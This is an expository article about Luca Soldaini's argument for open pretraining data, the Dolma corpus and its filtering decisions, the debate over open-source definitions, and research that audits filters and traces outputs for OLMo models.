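# Luca Soldaini on open pretraining data and transparency in language models

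## Soldaini's argument for opening training data

Luca Soldaini is a computer scientist who works on the text that large language models learn from. Soldaini and Kyle Lo led the data work for the OLMo family of language models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Soldaini was also first author of the paper on Dolma, a collection of about three trillion words and word pieces that Ai2 published for other researchers to use. Soldaini came to this work from information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant documents in large collections, and received a doctorate from Georgetown University in 2018. Soldaini worked on question answering at Amazon Alexa before joining Ai2 in 2022, according to the biography for Soldaini's 2024 Edinburgh seminar, *OLMo*. By May 2026 Soldaini had left for Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former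 Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Most of the text comes from the web, which is full of menus, boilerplate and duplicate pages, so developers clean it before use. Quality filters remove text that a rule or a classifier marks as unsuitable for training, and content filters remove toxic text or personal information. Deduplication removes repeated pages, documents or paragraphs. During training, developers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which let researchers see what it could do at a given point. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into one that follows instructions.

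Outsiders seldom learn what went into a model's pretraining corpus or what the filters removed. Soldaini argues that they need to know both to study or scrutinise the model properly.

### The argument of the Dolma paper

Soldaini makes his fullest case for opening training data in *Dolma*, a joint paper (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024). It begins by observing that, at the time, a few organisations built the most powerful models and kept most of the details to themselves. The makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their training data, including its size. Meta let people download Llama 2 but described its pretraining data only vaguely. *Dolma* argues that this secrecy harms both scientific progress and the public that uses the models, and gives two reasons for opening the data.

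One reason to open training data is that people who use language models, or build applications on them, make better decisions when they know what the models were trained on. Soldaini and coauthors cite evidence that models perform better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data, so a developer who wants a model for Italian contract law has good reason to ask how much of the data was on the subject. They also cite work on social biases in pretraining data, which may call for extra care when using the models.

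The other reason is that some research requires access to the corpus itself. To study memorisation, a researcher has to check whether a passage that the model produced also appears in the training text. Detecting benchmark contamination, where test questions have leaked into the corpus and inflate a model's score, takes a similar check. Researchers need the corpus for training data attribution too, which means trying to find the documents that shaped a given output. Soldaini and his co-authors also list deduplication and adversarial attacks, and expect people who train models to use such findings to improve their data practices.

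The paper's two claims differ in strength. Transparency "helps" users and developers, while open data is "necessary" for the research. This distinction seems right, because an honest, detailed summary of a corpus would support many of a developer's decisions, but no summary will show whether the corpus contained a particular exam question.

They also rest on different assumptions. The argument about informed users is closer to accountability, and it assumes that someone will read the data. Dolma holds about 2.3 trillion words, which would take one person more than 17,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, so users depend on researchers, journalists and search tools. The argument also assumes that the model in question was trained on the published corpus. Opening Dolma helps outsiders hold Ai2 to account for OLMo, but it doesn't help them do the same with OpenAI and its models.

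The scientific argument partly avoids this problem. Soldaini and colleagues followed the data sources and methods of earlier models so that others could use Dolma to "study (and scrutinize) language models being developed today", including closed ones. A finding about Dolma applies to a closed model only to the extent that Dolma resembles that model's training data. They could copy earlier recipes only "to the extent they are known", and they limited Dolma to English. They also departed from the recipes where openness required it. They left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of copyright lawsuits, and filtered personal information, which earlier recipes did not discuss. These changes make Dolma less representative of closed models' data on copyright and privacy, two of the things outsiders most want to examine.

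Still, other researchers have used Dolma to try to predict which data closed models might have trained on. Ai2's *Making a switch*, a later post about the corpus's licence, listed these attempts among Dolma's unexpected uses. Such predictions can suggest what data a company used, but they cannot prove it.

Open training data could also help developers of other models. The data sheet in *Dolma* (Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), issued with the first release, suggested that people could train new language models on the corpus, filter it further, or use its code portion for a programming assistant. OLMo's own history is better evidence. The team recounted it on Interconnects, a podcast hosted by their colleague Nathan Lambert. (The transcript is machine-generated, and the page warns that it is poor at attributing remarks to speakers.) When the project began in early 2023, no open corpus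 suited it. Lo recalled piecing one together based on what the papers on DeepMind's Gopher and the first Llama had disclosed. Soldaini remembered the team wishing it could skip the data work, but the data sample released by the Falcon model's developers was too small. The team started collecting sources in March and handed over a first version of Dolma at the end of June. Soldaini said that anyone content to train on OLMo's data today could start much faster.

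Dirk Groeneveld, who led OLMo's pretraining, described how the OLMo team benefited from another project's openness. After a training run for a 70-billion-parameter model failed in early 2024, the team looked for a model that had trained without the same instabilities. They chose Amber because the LLM360 project had published its data and setup. They then tested the differences between the two models one or two at a time until their own training ran smoothly. This is a single case, told by people committed to openness, and the published training settings may have mattered more than the text. But the team could not have made such a detailed comparison if LLM360 had released only Amber's weights.

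### What counts as open

Soldaini and colleagues define openness in two parts, sharing the data and documenting how it was curated. Developers can do either without the other. Meta described the data for the first Llama in some detail but did not release it. DeepMind documented Gopher's data but released neither the data nor the model.

Someone who downloads a finished corpus sees only the text that survived filtering, and has to learn from the documentation what the filters removed and why. Soldaini and colleagues dislike the standard term "quality filter" because such filters choose text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". On Interconnects, Soldaini made a similar point about documenting checkpoints. Ai2 could simply open its storage to the public, but the files would be "utterly useless" unless the people who made them also wrote down what they knew. Lo gave the example of a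 mid-2024 version of OLMo that was released with its weights and checkpoints but no blog post or proper documentation, and proved one of the harder versions to use for research.

Anyone can download, and often adapt, the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer says anything about its data. Ai2 calls OLMo fully open because it also releases the training data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. Companies release much less than this for most of the models they call open.

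The Open Source AI Definition falls between these positions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published it in October 2024. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that developers need not release their training data to qualify, but must give "sufficiently detailed information" about it for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The standard is a little stricter than that summary suggests. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, developers must share whatever data they legally can, say where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records.

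The Initiative had serious reasons for stopping there, some of them legal. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while the definition was still a draft, used the example of the Pile, an open corpus used to train the Pythia models. Its hosts took it down after an allegation of copyright infringement, yet sharing it appeared to be lawful in Japan. If open source status depended on publishing the corpus, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, and it might lose that status after a takedown. The post said that Dolma seemed to face the same uncertainties, although nobody had sued Ai2. The Open Source Initiative's *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* added that exceptions for text and data mining can allow a developer to train on protected works without allowing anyone to republish them. A duty to republish would prevent open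 source developers from relying on those exceptions, while their closed competitors could still use them.

With some privacy-preserving methods, such as federated learning, there is also no assembled dataset to publish. And the Initiative disputed the analogy between training data and source code. Programmers change software by editing its source, whereas people who modify a language model usually start from the trained parameters. Volunteers who helped draft the definition ranked the code for training and data processing above the data.

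Critics answered on the Initiative's forum, where juliaferraioli argued in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that people must be able to retrain a system from its original data, even if few do so now. A representative of the Initiative had replied that nobody rebuilds OLMo or Pythia from scratch just to check the result, and that a second run would not produce an identical model. Another participant doubted that anyone could recreate an equivalent system from a description, and could not see how to test whether a description was good enough. A language scientist in the same thread argued that auditing a dataset and explaining a model's behaviour both require access to the text.

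The two sides disagree largely because the Open Source Initiative was mainly asking what a person needs in order to modify a system, while Soldaini and colleagues were asking what a person needs in order to study one. The Initiative's answer is reasonable for its purpose. But researchers cannot use a substantially equivalent model, rebuilt from similar data, to find out which passages the original memorised or which test questions it had already seen. The Initiative came close to granting this when it wrote that openly shareable data offers "the best way to enable users to study the system". For the research questions in the Dolma paper, the stricter standard is therefore better justified, and the Initiative's objections concern whether developers can meet it.

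The Initiative's standard is stricter than the Dolma paper's definition on licensing. It rules out restrictions on how people may use a system, and its reviewers said that the BLOOM and StarCoder models would fail for that reason. The Dolma paper's definition doesn't cover licences. Ai2 first released Dolma under terms that restricted its use and required people to report what they derived from it, and one forum participant argued that OLMo should therefore fail the Initiative's test. Ai2 later moved the corpus to a permissive licence. OLMo was among the models that passed the Initiative's validation exercise, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

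Ai2 restated its position in 2025, when OpenAI released open-weight models. OpenAI described their architecture in considerable detail but said only that the training data focused on "STEM, coding, and general knowledge". Hanna Hajishirzi, then a senior director at Ai2 and a leader of OLMo, welcomed the release in a press statement. GeekWire reported that she added that meaningful progress also takes open data, transparent training methods, intermediate checkpoints and shared evaluations.

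### How Soldaini put the case in public

Soldaini's August 2023 post announcing Dolma on Ai2's blog already contained the two-part idea of openness. As quoted in *Allen Institute for AI Releases Largest Open Text Dataset Ever*, the post described building OLMo openly by "releasing artifacts and documenting processes we followed throughout this project". Soldaini called the approach the most appropriate for a first attempt, but added that this "doesn't mean it's the best or only way". The same report said that openness would enhance accountability, but that was the reporter's paraphrase. McKay, in *Allen Institute Unveils Dolma, Largest Open Training Dataset for Large Language Models*, summarised the aim as a dataset that was transparent and open for scrutiny, in response to researchers' concern about their limited access to corpora.

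Soldaini's later talks put more emphasis on science. The abstract for the Edinburgh seminar in July 2024 includes a complaint that fewer and fewer developers disclose how they make their models, and questions about training methods and energy use as well as corpora. In 2025 Soldaini gave a keynote at a workshop on open science for foundation models at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In the abstract in *OLMo & Friends*, Soldaini wrote that opacity makes research on the models difficult and "limits overall progress in the field", even where developers distribute the models openly. The abstract contains no separate appeal to accountability or the public's right to know. On a personal website that year, Soldaini described the research goal as "maximizing transparency" in how developers create, train and evaluate language models.

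Discussing OLMo 2 on Interconnects, Soldaini was less settled about the project's purpose. The first OLMo existed to help others research language models, and Ai2 released every component because everyone should have such tools. But Soldaini said the role of OLMo "keeps evolving", and the team now also hoped to work on capabilities that companies overlook. The example was Molmo, an Ai2 model for images and text that can point at things in a picture, which is useful in robotics. Groeneveld kept closer to the original purpose, saying that OLMo was first of all an object for research, so other people had to be able to train and modify it.

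Soldaini also argued that Ai2 should keep pretraining its own models only as long as doing so added something useful and of general interest, and that starting from scratch would waste computing power when someone else's pretrained model would serve an application well. This is a sensible use of resources, but it has a drawback by Soldaini's own argument, because a team that builds on another developer's weights also inherits whatever that developer has not disclosed about the data.

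Ai2 has so far kept its pretraining open. When Soldaini and Lambert presented Olmo 3 in November 2025, the description of The MAD Podcast's *Open Source AI Strikes Back* (2025) drew the same contrast with laboratories that release only model weights. A year later, after Soldaini had left, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five fully open base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, small enough for researchers with modest computing power to study how language models learn.

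## Dolma: what was released and what its documentation reveals

Ai2 first released Dolma in August 2023 and revised it several times. The paper by Soldaini and colleagues covers version 1.6, from January 2024, and includes a data sheet that lists the filters and their settings. Ai2 also published the code. The OLMo team has since replaced most of the recipe, but it still shows the decisions behind a pretraining corpus and how much an outsider can check when a developer documents them.

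### Six sources

Dolma 1.6 contains 3.059 trillion tokens in almost 4.4 billion documents. The team reduced about 200 terabytes of raw text to about 11.

| Source | Kind of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 |
| GitHub | Code | 210 | 411 |
| Reddit | Social media posts | 377 | 89 |
| Semantic Scholar | Academic papers | 38.8 | 70 |
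| Project Gutenberg | Public-domain books | 0.056 | 6.0 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedic text | 6.2 | 4.3 |

Web pages supply 81% of the tokens. Elsewhere the paper gives a larger figure for web text, 2.28 trillion tokens, probably because that figure includes C4, an older cleaned web corpus that the team added. Books supply very little. The team left out Books3 and relied instead on Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly old enough to be out of copyright in the United States.

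### From web page to training text

The web text came from 25 Common Crawl snapshots from early 2020 to early 2023. The team first ran CCNet, an existing tool that scores each page on how likely it is to be in English. Dropping pages that scored below 0.5 removed 61.7% of the data by size. CCNet also deletes paragraphs that recur across many pages, mostly headers and navigation menus, which removed about 70% of paragraphs. Together the two steps cut the data from 175.1 terabytes to 27.7.

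The team then removed duplicates. Common Crawl often revisits the same address, so the team kept one copy per URL, which eliminated 53.2% of documents. It then removed documents with identical text, such as a news story that several newspapers had run, which eliminated 14.9% of the rest. Together, the two steps left about 40% of the documents that had reached this stage. The team deduplicated early because it takes little compute and leaves less text for the slower filters. It used a Bloom filter, a compact record of what a program has already processed. A Bloom filter catches every exact repeat but occasionally flags new text as a repeat, so Dolma may have lost a little unique text.

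The quality rules came from the earlier Gopher and C4 corpora. The Gopher rules reject a document if it has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, its median word is shorter than three letters or longer than ten, or it contains fewer than two of eight common words such as "the", "of" and "with". Other Gopher rules catch repetitive pages. The team took only one rule from C4, which targets lines without final punctuation. According to the main text, this rule deletes paragraphs that lack final punctuation, but according to the data sheet, it deletes documents in which more than half the lines lack it. The Gopher rules flagged 15.23% of characters and the punctuation rule 22.73%.

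Soldaini and colleagues regard "quality" filters as ideological, although the word suggests that the surviving text is more informative or comprehensive. A rule about full stops, for example, probably favours continuous prose over poems, recipes and chat logs, however good they are. CCNet scores pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, and it ranked 49.6% of the web text low. The team expected its own rules to remove more of the low-ranked pages, but the proportion of such pages stayed the same, which suggests that the two methods measure different kinds of quality. The team decided against using a trained model to judge quality, citing the arguments of the developers of Gopher and Falcon.

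Content filters then removed toxic sentences and masked personal information. Finally, the team removed duplicate paragraphs, 18.7% of the total, including boilerplate such as an author's byline repeated under every article. This step came last because deleting paragraphs breaks up documents and makes their content harder to analyse.

Ai2 kept an earlier version of the web text, saved after language filtering, but does not offer it for download and asks anyone who needs it to contact the authors. Otherwise, anyone who wants to see the rejected pages has to download Common Crawl and rerun the published code. The team estimated that filtering 200 terabytes would take five days on one large rented server.

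### Testing the decisions

The team ran data ablations where earlier recipes conflicted or left a choice unspecified. It trained otherwise identical models on data that differed in one curation decision and compared the results. The team trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on only 150 billion tokens, about a twentieth of Dolma, because full training runs would have cost too much. It tested the models on eight sets of questions about science, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning, and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

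Some of the results were hard to predict. The punctuation rule alone did better than the full set of Gopher rules or C4 rules, and the best combination was the Gopher rules plus the punctuation rule. Models trained on Reddit data did better when each post stood alone than when the team joined posts into conversations. Adding code to the training data helped with tasks that involve no code. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, a model trained without code scored zero, while models trained with 5% and 15% code scored 8.8 and 10.1.

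The team also compared Dolma with five other open corpora by training a model on a sample of each. Models trained on corpora with several kinds of source, such as Dolma and the Pile, predicted text across many subjects better than models trained only on web pages. This supports the effort spent on Dolma's smaller sources, even though they make up less than a fifth of the corpus.

The team needed question sets that were not already in the corpus. A search found six complete benchmark datasets, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, and more than 90% of HumanEval, a test of programming. Many came from GitHub projects that contained copies of the test files. The team excluded these from its eight question sets but used perplexity on HumanEval to compare rules for filtering code, and leaked questions could have distorted that comparison. Finding this weakness required both a search of the corpus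 and an account of the experiments.

### The toxicity threshold

To find toxic text, the team trained two small classifiers on the Jigsaw dataset, a public collection of forum comments with labels such as "threat", "insult" and "obscene". One classifier detects hateful language and the other detects obscene abuse. Each scores individual sentences, and the team deleted any sentence that scored above a threshold. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so the team compared two very different thresholds. The permissive threshold, 0.4, removed 5.5–7.3% of the text. The strict threshold, 0.0004, removed sentences with even a slight sign of toxicity, which made up 29.1–34.9% of the text.

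The strict setting generally gave better models, but the team chose the permissive one. The team's filters overlapped very little, so together they removed more text than expected. With the strict threshold, Dolma would have fallen short of its target of two to three trillion tokens. Here, the goal of settling doubtful questions by what made models perform best conflicted with the goal of building a corpus big enough to train large models.

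The team was partly responsible for the shortage of text. Common Crawl had 97 snapshots by February 2024, and the team had used 25. To save storage and computing, it had downloaded only what it expected to need. With more snapshots, it could have filtered more strictly and still reached the size it wanted. Soldaini and colleagues largely conceded this and said future versions would start from more web text and filter it more strictly.

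In the team's defence, the experiment does not show that the strict threshold would have been better for the whole corpus. Every test model was trained on at most 150 billion tokens, whichever threshold applied, so the comparison measured the benefit of cleaner text but not the harm from having less of it. A full-sized model might have gained more from the extra tokens than from stricter filtering. It is also unclear why strict filtering helped. A filter that deletes about a third of the text must remove a lot that few readers would call toxic, and some of that may have been poor training material. The eight question sets also did not measure how often a model produces toxic language, although reducing that is the usual reason for toxicity filtering.

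Outsiders can have this argument only because the team published the thresholds, the removal rates and the results. Other developers disclose little of this, as the paper's survey shows. OpenAI said it had removed erotic content from GPT-4's data using word lists and classifiers, and Google said it had identified toxic text for PaLM 2 with Perspective API. Neither published a threshold or compared alternatives. Even Dolma's documentation is inconsistent. In the data sheet, the share of data flagged at the 0.4 threshold is 1.01%, which differs from the main text without explanation.

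The permissive choice also lets other developers apply the strict setting themselves. If Dolma had been released with strict filtering, they could not have restored the deleted sentences from it.

### Masking personal information

Dolma was too large for the model-based tools that detect personal information, so the team searched for fixed patterns of characters that matched email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses that identify devices on the internet. If a web page had five or fewer matches, the team replaced each with a placeholder. It deleted pages with six or more, reasoning that a page full of contact details probably exposes other personal information. Whether the team masked the details or deleted the page made no difference to model performance.

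This method does not look for names, home addresses, medical details or bank account numbers. The phone pattern in the data sheet matches ten-digit numbers in the North American format, and the IP pattern matches only the older of the two IP address formats. The data sheet appears to have swapped the labels on these two patterns. The method would also miss an email address with "at" spelled out. Soldaini and his colleagues accepted some loss of accuracy for speed, but did not estimate how much personal information remained.

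The figures are inconsistent here as well. The main text says that the team masked details in 0.02% of web documents and deleted 0.001%, while the data sheet gives 0.05% and 0.11%. Anyone can check the masking figures by counting placeholders in the corpus, but the deletion figures are harder to check because the deleted pages are no longer there.

### The model and the stated limits

As a final check, the team trained OLMo-1B on about three trillion tokens of Dolma. It averaged 60.3 on the eight question sets, against 59.4 for TinyLlama, 54.5 for Pythia and 66.5 for StableLM 2. TinyLlama is the fairest comparison because it is similar in size and was trained on a similar number of tokens. OLMo-1B scored higher than TinyLlama on four sets, the same on one and lower on three. Dolma was therefore good enough to train a competitive small model, but the result does not show that it was better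 than other corpora. The team could not tell how much of StableLM 2's lead came from its training data, because its developers had not disclosed the data's composition.

Soldaini and colleagues acknowledged several limits of the work. Dolma is in English, which they said reinforces the treatment of English as the default language, and models trained on it will be of little use in other languages. They tested their decisions on models of about one billion parameters, although many language models have 7 to 70 billion, and warned that some decisions might not matter at larger sizes. They also said nobody could fully inspect a corpus this big, even with search tools.

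### How the recipe changed

The team soon relied less on its own web text. In April 2024, Ai2 released Dolma 1.7 with new sources, more quality filtering and fuzzy deduplication, which removes near-copies as well as exact ones. In *OLMo 1.7–7B*, Ai2 credited the accompanying model's higher scores to better data, a second stage of training and changes in architecture. Soldaini and colleagues reported that the new data improved results even with the same model. The second stage used 50 billion tokens from a selected part of the corpus. The team left Dolma's Common Crawl text out of that selection, according to VentureBeat's *AI2's open source OLMo model gets a more diversified dataset, two-stage curriculum*.

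OLMo 2 dropped that text from the main stage too. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) reported in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that 3.71 trillion of the 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens came from DCLM-Baseline, a separate open web corpus. The team kept academic papers, mathematical text and encyclopedia pages from Dolma, but Reddit and Project Gutenberg no longer appear among the sources. The team also found that long runs of repeated phrases often coincided with sudden instabilities in training. Filtering out these runs made the instabilities rarer but did not end them. A shorter second stage, now called mid-training, used more strictly selected web pages along with papers, instructions and synthetic maths problems.

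DCLM's creators had selected pages with a trained quality classifier, the kind of tool that Dolma's team had decided against. Ai2 trained its own quality classifier for Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a new corpus, Dolma 3, whose web text started as 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Simple rules cut the number of documents to 38.8 billion, and three rounds of deduplication cut it to 9.7 billion. About 38 of every 1,000 original documents reached the pool of cleaned text, and about 12 contributed to the final training mix.

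The classifier chose among the documents in that pool. Its examples of good text came from collections of instructions and chatbot conversations and from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations from Reddit, while a sample of ordinary web pages served as bad text. "Quality" in Olmo 3 therefore means roughly that a page resembles a helpful answer to a question. The team sorted the web text into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, dropped the lowest levels and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

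To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used their test scores to predict the best mixture. That mixture greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software pages. When the team changed the tests to emphasise question answering, mathematics or coding, the method produced different mixtures. This strengthens the 2024 objection to the word "quality", because the choice of tests now helps decide which subjects a model is trained on. But the classifier is public, so critics can run it on any text.

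Ettinger and colleagues also improved the handling of personal information, at least in the academic PDFs that make up 13.6% of the training mix. They used two language models to look for sensitive details and identify the type of document, and then asked whether people normally publish documents of that type. A conference paper can list its authors' employers, for example, but a bank statement with the same details must be removed. The method removed 4.9% of the PDFs that reached this step. The larger starting collection fulfilled half of the Dolma paper's promise about toxic text, but the main account of the new web pipeline mentions a blocklist of spam and adult sites and no toxicity classifier or threshold.

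Olmo 3 also brought back some of the opacity that Ai2 had set out to remove. More than half of its 100 billion mid-training tokens are synthetic. The team had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and Alibaba's Qwen models rewrite mathematical web pages, and it included reasoning examples from Google's Gemini. Anyone can read this text, but outsiders cannot trace the models' output to its original sources because the developers of those models have not released their training data.

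Most of the data from these projects is public. Soldaini and colleagues' repository for the original Dolma is still online, and its files have not changed for more than two years. Ai2 reported that other researchers had used the corpus to train multilingual models and test more efficient training methods. Walsh and colleagues released the data for both stages of OLMo 2, along with thousands of checkpoints. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the training mixes, smaller samples for researchers with less computing power, and the pools from which they drew the mixes. The pretraining pool holds about 10 billion documents and the final mix about 3.9 billion. Outsiders can therefore read about six billion documents that passed the first cleaning but that the team left out of the mix, which the original Dolma release did not allow.

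## Auditing filters and tracing outputs

Publishing a corpus and its recipe helps outsiders only if they can learn from them. Soldaini worked on two relevant projects, an audit of common web filters and a tool that matches a model's outputs to its training text. Researchers elsewhere have used OLMo's data, code and checkpoints to study their own questions.

### Whose pages filters remove

Web pages rarely carry reliable information about who wrote them, so developers seldom know whose writing their filters discard. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), including Soldaini, addressed this by using the "about" pages where website owners describe themselves. They found 10.3 million sites with such pages in 24 Common Crawl snapshots. They extracted each site's topic from these pages and, where possible, its country and the owner's occupation. They then ran ten filters on another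 randomly chosen page from each site.

Six of the filters measured quality. Five of these scored a page by its resemblance to reference text, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to. The developers of GPT-3, the first Llama and the Pile had used versions of these five. The sixth quality filter was the set of Gopher rules also used for Dolma. The other four filters tested whether a page was in English.

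The Gopher rules removed more than a quarter of the pages, but the share varied widely with the kind of site:

| Sites grouped by | Least removed | Most removed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law (19%) | Women's fashion (47%) |
| Occupation or role | Counsellors (16%) | Jewellery designers (42%) |
| Region | Northern Europe (26%) | Eastern Asia (31%) |

The remaining filters score each page, so Lucy and colleagues removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth and checked whose pages were lost. A reconstruction of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, over three times the overall rate. When they kept only the top tenth, the same filter kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. That filter's reference text included pages popular on Reddit, and filters of this kind scored news sites highly. The "quality" score therefore partly measured subject matter. All five filters based on reference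 text also gave slightly lower scores to pages from less prestigious occupations.

The widest regional gap came from CLD2, a language filter the Pile's developers used, which was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Many East Asian sites sold industrial equipment, a topic that scored badly everywhere, but Asia still had the lowest scores on all four language filters after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. Some of the pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English but contained names of people, places or products that made the filter misidentify the language.

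Some expected biases did not appear. Individuals' pages survived more often than organisations' pages, and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores.

The study began with pages that one language filter had already accepted as English, so it could not count what that filter had rejected. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, although developers combine them, and did not train models to see what the removals changed. They also left out race and gender, which people seldom state on About pages. *Data Caricatures* (2025) later evaluated 16 filters on African American Language, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared filters by the gender and origin of the people a text mentions. Removal is not always a harm, since some website owners would rather keep their writing out of language models.

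For this audit, Lucy and colleagues needed raw web pages, which Common Crawl supplies, and descriptions of filters precise enough to rebuild them. DeepMind's published account was sufficient for the Gopher rules. They did not need Dolma or any other finished corpus, and open weights would not have helped. The audit is therefore evidence that documentation, the second half of Soldaini and colleagues' definition of openness, is useful. Poor documentation also limited the audit, because the developers of leading commercial models do not say in enough detail which filters they combine.

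### Matching outputs to training text

The second project, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, with Soldaini again a co-author), does depend on the full corpus. The tool highlights passages in an OLMo response that appear word for word in the model's training data and lets users open the matching documents. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds on average for responses of about 458 tokens.

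The speed comes from an index that Liu and colleagues prepared in advance. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. The program looks up a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain it, which takes about 40 steps. If the whole phrase is missing, the entries on either side of its place in the list share the longest possible opening with it. One lookup therefore finds the longest match from any starting point in the response. The tool works as follows:

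1. It finds the longest matching passage from each starting point. A passage must consist of whole words and stay within one sentence or line, and the program drops any passage that lies inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. This favours long passages and unusual words.
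3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula based on the words that each document shares with the user's prompt and the response. Stronger colours mark the more relevant matches.

In one of the paper's examples, OLMo wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The program retrieved ten training documents that contained those exact words. A user can open one, read the surrounding text and follow a link to the original web page to judge whether the source is reliable.

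This does not show that any of the ten documents caused OLMo to write the sentence. Pages that call the event by its usual name, the "World's Fair", would not match, even if the model had learned the fact from thousands of them. A model can also produce a string from its training data without having memorised it. In another example, OLMo solved a competition problem by calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same line of working appears in its post-training data, so the model may have either recalled the line or worked it out.

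To establish the cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without the documents and see whether its answer changed, which would take far too much computation. Influence functions, which mathematically estimate a training example's effect, also require too much computation for trillions of tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore warn users against treating the documents as causes of an output or as citations that support it. The tool is also an imperfect guide to related reading. In Liu and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4o rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

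Outsiders have met the same limit. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study moral judgments by OLMo 2, but word-for-word matching could not explain why the model decided as it did. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is short and has little room for copied text, so the low figure does not show that training data had little effect on the decision.

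OLMoTrace needs the complete training data but not the model's weights, so open weights alone would not have been enough. A company could run the tool on a secret corpus and show its users the matches. Those users would have to trust the company to search the whole corpus and report every match, whereas anyone can repeat a search of OLMo's data.

### What outside researchers have found

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model. In this form of post-training, the model is rewarded for solving problems correctly. Many earlier studies had started from Alibaba's Qwen models, whose developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in the models' pretraining data. Researchers therefore could not easily separate the effects of reinforcement learning from behaviors the model already had.

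Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Harvard, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. They used OLMo's training code but not its weights, and trained on open mathematics datasets rather than Dolma. They trained most of the models on two collections of mathematical text and varying amounts of three sets of worked problems. Two of these sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, give solutions as short programs in recognisably different formats, while OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language. The researchers could therefore tell from the format of an answer which set the model was imitating.

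During reinforcement learning on school-level word problems, the models' answers quickly came to follow mostly one format. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but soon almost all of them were in the TinyGSM format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started from similar proportions but ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 format and was less accurate. Reinforcement learning also improved scores on MATH-500, a test with harder problems. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets rose from 33.4% to 43.8%, while one whose only worked problems came from TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6%.

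Zhao and colleagues had to change the pretraining data and train again for this experiment, which they could not have done with open weights alone. The experiment is good evidence for the value of open datasets and training code, but little evidence for the value of Dolma itself. Hoyeon Chang and colleagues did use Dolma. According to Ai2's *Studying how models learn*, they restarted training from OLMo checkpoints, added new facts to Dolma's text, and watched the model learn and then forget them.

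The most direct scrutiny of Ai2's own work is *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), in which Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for differently worded versions of benchmark questions. They converted the texts into numerical representations that place similar meanings close together, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches were equivalent. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder test.

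They then measured how much such text could inflate a score. They rewrote half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and added the rewritten versions to training data at the rate they had estimated from Olmo 3, about four equivalents of each question per 10,000 examples. On the other half of the test, models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the rewritten questions. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

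The search also showed that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test word for word, although Ai2 had reported the model's score on that test. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Outsiders found a fault that the developers had missed and that cast doubt on a published result, which is what the Dolma paper said open data would allow.

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists this study among several for which a fully open model "was essential". That is true of the search but not of the whole study, since Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the MuSR experiment on two Qwen models with undisclosed pretraining data. They also worried that Olmo 3 may look unusually contaminated only because outsiders can check it, and that penalizing it for being open to checks would give other developers a reason to keep their data secret.

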